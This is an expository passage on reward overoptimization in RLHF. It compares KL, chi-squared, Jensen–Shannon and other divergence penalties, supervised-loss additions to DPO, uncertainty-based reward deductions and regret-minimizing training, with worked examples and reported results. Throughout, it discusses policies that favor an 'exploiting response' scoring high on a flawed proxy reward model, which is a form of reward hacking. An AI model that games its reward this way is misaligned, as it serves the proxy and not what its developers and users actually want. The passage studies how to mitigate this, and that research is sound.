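An f-divergence averages a convex function f(z) of the density ratio z over the reference policy's responses. Replacing KL with another f-divergence changes the marginal penalty, which is how much the penalty increases when a response is given slightly more probability. The derivation of χPO uses this marginal penalty.

Much of the family fits one formula. For an α-divergence, the marginal penalty, apart from a constant, is

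β(1 − z^(−α))/α.

At α = −1 this is β(z − 1), the chi-squared penalty. As α approaches 0 it becomes β log z, the usual KL penalty. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/z), which corresponds to KL(π_ref‖π). In this literature, KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL and the usual penalty is the reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of π and π_ref from their equal mixture, and its marginal penalty is (β/2) log[2z/(1 + z)].

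The table shows the marginal penalty at three density ratios. The last two columns apply each penalty to the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an exploiting response. The weight is 4 for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for the others, so that all the penalties agree for very small changes.

| Divergence | Ratio 10 | Ratio 1,000 | Ratio 1 million | Probability of exploiting response | Gold reward |
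|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Usual (reverse) KL | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| α = ½ | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| Forward KL | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.47 | −0.38 |

The marginal penalty levels off under forward KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and α-divergences with α between 0 and 1. Once a response has become much more probable, raising its probability further adds almost no extra penalty. In this respect these divergences are weaker than the usual KL penalty, and a developer would need a larger β to restrain a response that exploits the reward model equally well.

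Jensen–Shannon divergence and forward KL do more to preserve variety than the usual KL. When a response becomes 100 times less probable than under the reference policy, the marginal penalty is −4.6 for the usual KL, −7.8 for Jensen–Shannon and −99 for forward KL. The larger negative values push the policy more strongly to keep giving every response that the reference policy gives.

The two main studies of these divergences focus on this effect. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models toward a chosen target distribution and found that no divergence was best overall. Jensen–Shannon balanced alignment and diversity well and often did much better than forward KL. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to these divergences by replacing log z in its loss with the marginal penalty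 for another divergence, and also reported a balance between alignment and diversity.

Neither result shows that these divergences reduce overoptimization. A policy can give varied responses and still favor those whose proxy reward is too high. The marginal penalties suggest switching from the usual KL to Jensen–Shannon or forward KL would make this problem worse at a comparable β. The better candidates are penalties that keep growing with the density ratio, such as chi-squared and the weaker power that χPO used in most of its experiments.

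### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another remedy adds a supervised loss to DPO's KL-based loss to keep certain responses probable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, interpret the supervised loss as a form of pessimism about the reward model.

The connection follows from the formula for the penalized optimum. For a reward model r whose best policy is π, the highest value of the penalized objective is β log Z. A baseline policy's responses have an average score of β log Z plus the baseline's average of β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The apparent advantage of π over the baseline is therefore

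−β × the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the baseline's responses.

A pessimist choosing among reward models that fit the comparisons well would pick one that makes this advantage small. This is equivalent to picking a policy that keeps the baseline's responses probable, as the supervised loss does. Training needs no extra model, but the developer has to choose the baseline responses and the weight on the supervised loss.

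This method has a coverage guarantee only when the set of reward models is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members. Full pessimism would judge each policy by the reward model that is worst for that policy. The combined loss instead chooses one reward model first and then uses the policy that scores best under it. Convexity matters because it makes the two procedures give the same answer.

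The earlier example with four responses shows why blends matter. The supervised loss does not distinguish the right reward model from the wrong one, which swaps the scores of the two rare responses. A blend of the two models would score both rare responses 0.5. With β = 0.1, the blend's best policy gives the safe response 97% of the time and has a gold reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the wrong model's policy. The supervised loss would be lower for the blend, because the reference policy's responses are more probable under the blend's policy. But the blend cannot be chosen if the set contains only the two original models.

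Huang and colleagues used just two reward models like these to prove that the guarantee fails without convexity. A large neural network is much more flexible and may be able to approximate a useful blend. The researchers also note a contrast with online training, where the policy collects new comparisons as it learns. Subtracting the supervised loss in that setting encourages exploration, and researchers have proved a guarantee for that version without assuming convexity.

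In practice, adding the supervised loss did not improve on plain DPO in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The remaining proposals change the score that training maximizes. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over possible scores. They ask which single number should represent that distribution in the usual KL-penalized objective.

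For a pessimistic answer, imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution p with another distribution, Q, to lower the average score. The adversary must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. This is the ordinary penalized problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β). The resulting score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over p. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

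μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule that Coste and colleagues used with ensembles, except that β sets the size of the deduction. The exact formula also includes their other two rules, since it approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest possible score as β shrinks.

The derivation penalizes uncertainty because it assumes an adversary, a choice made to guard against the reward model's errors, so it does not prove that pessimism is correct. Hahami and colleagues show that the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty instead leads to μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward for uncertain responses.

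The normal approximation can also fail badly at small β. For example, in the earlier ensemble, four models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it 7, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | −97 |

At β = 1, the approximation is already below every model's score. At β = 0.02, a typical weight in RLHF, it is meaningless. The researchers point out that the approximation is too pessimistic at small β, and they let the adversary have a different weight from the KL penalty. But the developer then has to tune that second weight, which removes one of the formula's main advantages.

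The formula also requires a good estimate of the uncertainty. With an ensemble of five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. Another method estimates a distribution for the reward model's last layer, which takes only one run of the model per response. In either case, the estimated variance has to match the reward model's real errors, and an ensemble's variance misses any error that all its models share. The paper contains no training experiments, so the evidence for the variance rule still comes from the earlier work on ensembles.

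### Training for the lowest worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the objection that a tighter KL limit leaves the policy optimizing the same flawed proxy. The researchers call KL control a last-resort hedge and argue for correcting the reward first.

A KL limit can still be useful even though, as the objection says, it does not repair the proxy. Reward models are usually more accurate near the reference policy, which is why gold reward rises at first. Any correction also needs a source of information about the proxy's errors.

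The proposed correction assumes that the proxy's scores for a prompt could be wrong by a total of at most δ across all responses. It minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of that of the best policy for the same possible set of rewards. Standard robust optimization would instead maximize worst-case reward.

Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the probabilities that each approach assigns to them, in that order.

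| Error budget δ | Best worst-case reward | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 |

Both approaches spread probability more evenly as the budget grows, but minimizing regret keeps more of it on the highest-scoring responses. The paper proves that minimizing regret gives at least as much gold reward as the other approach whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly.

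Severe overoptimization occurs when the ranking is wrong. If the three responses are the exploiting, good and ordinary ones from the earlier example, their gold rewards are −1, 1 and 0. With δ = 2, minimizing regret gives a gold reward of −0.5, compared with 0 for the standard approach. The objective also ignores the reference policy's probabilities, so it discounts a high score for a strange response no more than a high score for a common one.

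For language models, the researchers use GRPO without a KL penalty and add a bonus to each sampled response's proxy reward. The bonus is larger for responses with high scores and low probabilities, which keeps the policy from concentrating on a few answers. KL divergence from the reference policy still influences training as a measure of uncertainty. The error budget grows with it because the reward model is probably less accurate further from the reference policy.

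The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and scored it with a separate, larger reward model (the gold model). The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's largest improvement in gold reward over the starting policy, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method, growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
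| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret method, simpler version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance deduction | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The table compares peaks, so it shows what each method could achieve with ideal early stopping. The regret method reached a higher gold reward than GRPO at a lower KL, which is evidence of a better gold–KL frontier. Both ensemble methods peaked below plain GRPO, so a developer who could find the right stopping point would have done better on this task without them. The comparison did not include a run with an ordinary KL penalty.

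The result also depends on careful tuning. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response, peaked below GRPO. The researchers set the initial error budget by comparing the proxy with a gold model on a small set of prompts, and tuned the other settings on validation prompts scored by the stronger reward model. A developer with access to such a model could also use it to stop plain GRPO near its peak, so the correction gained at most the difference between 1.27 and 1.43 in this experiment.
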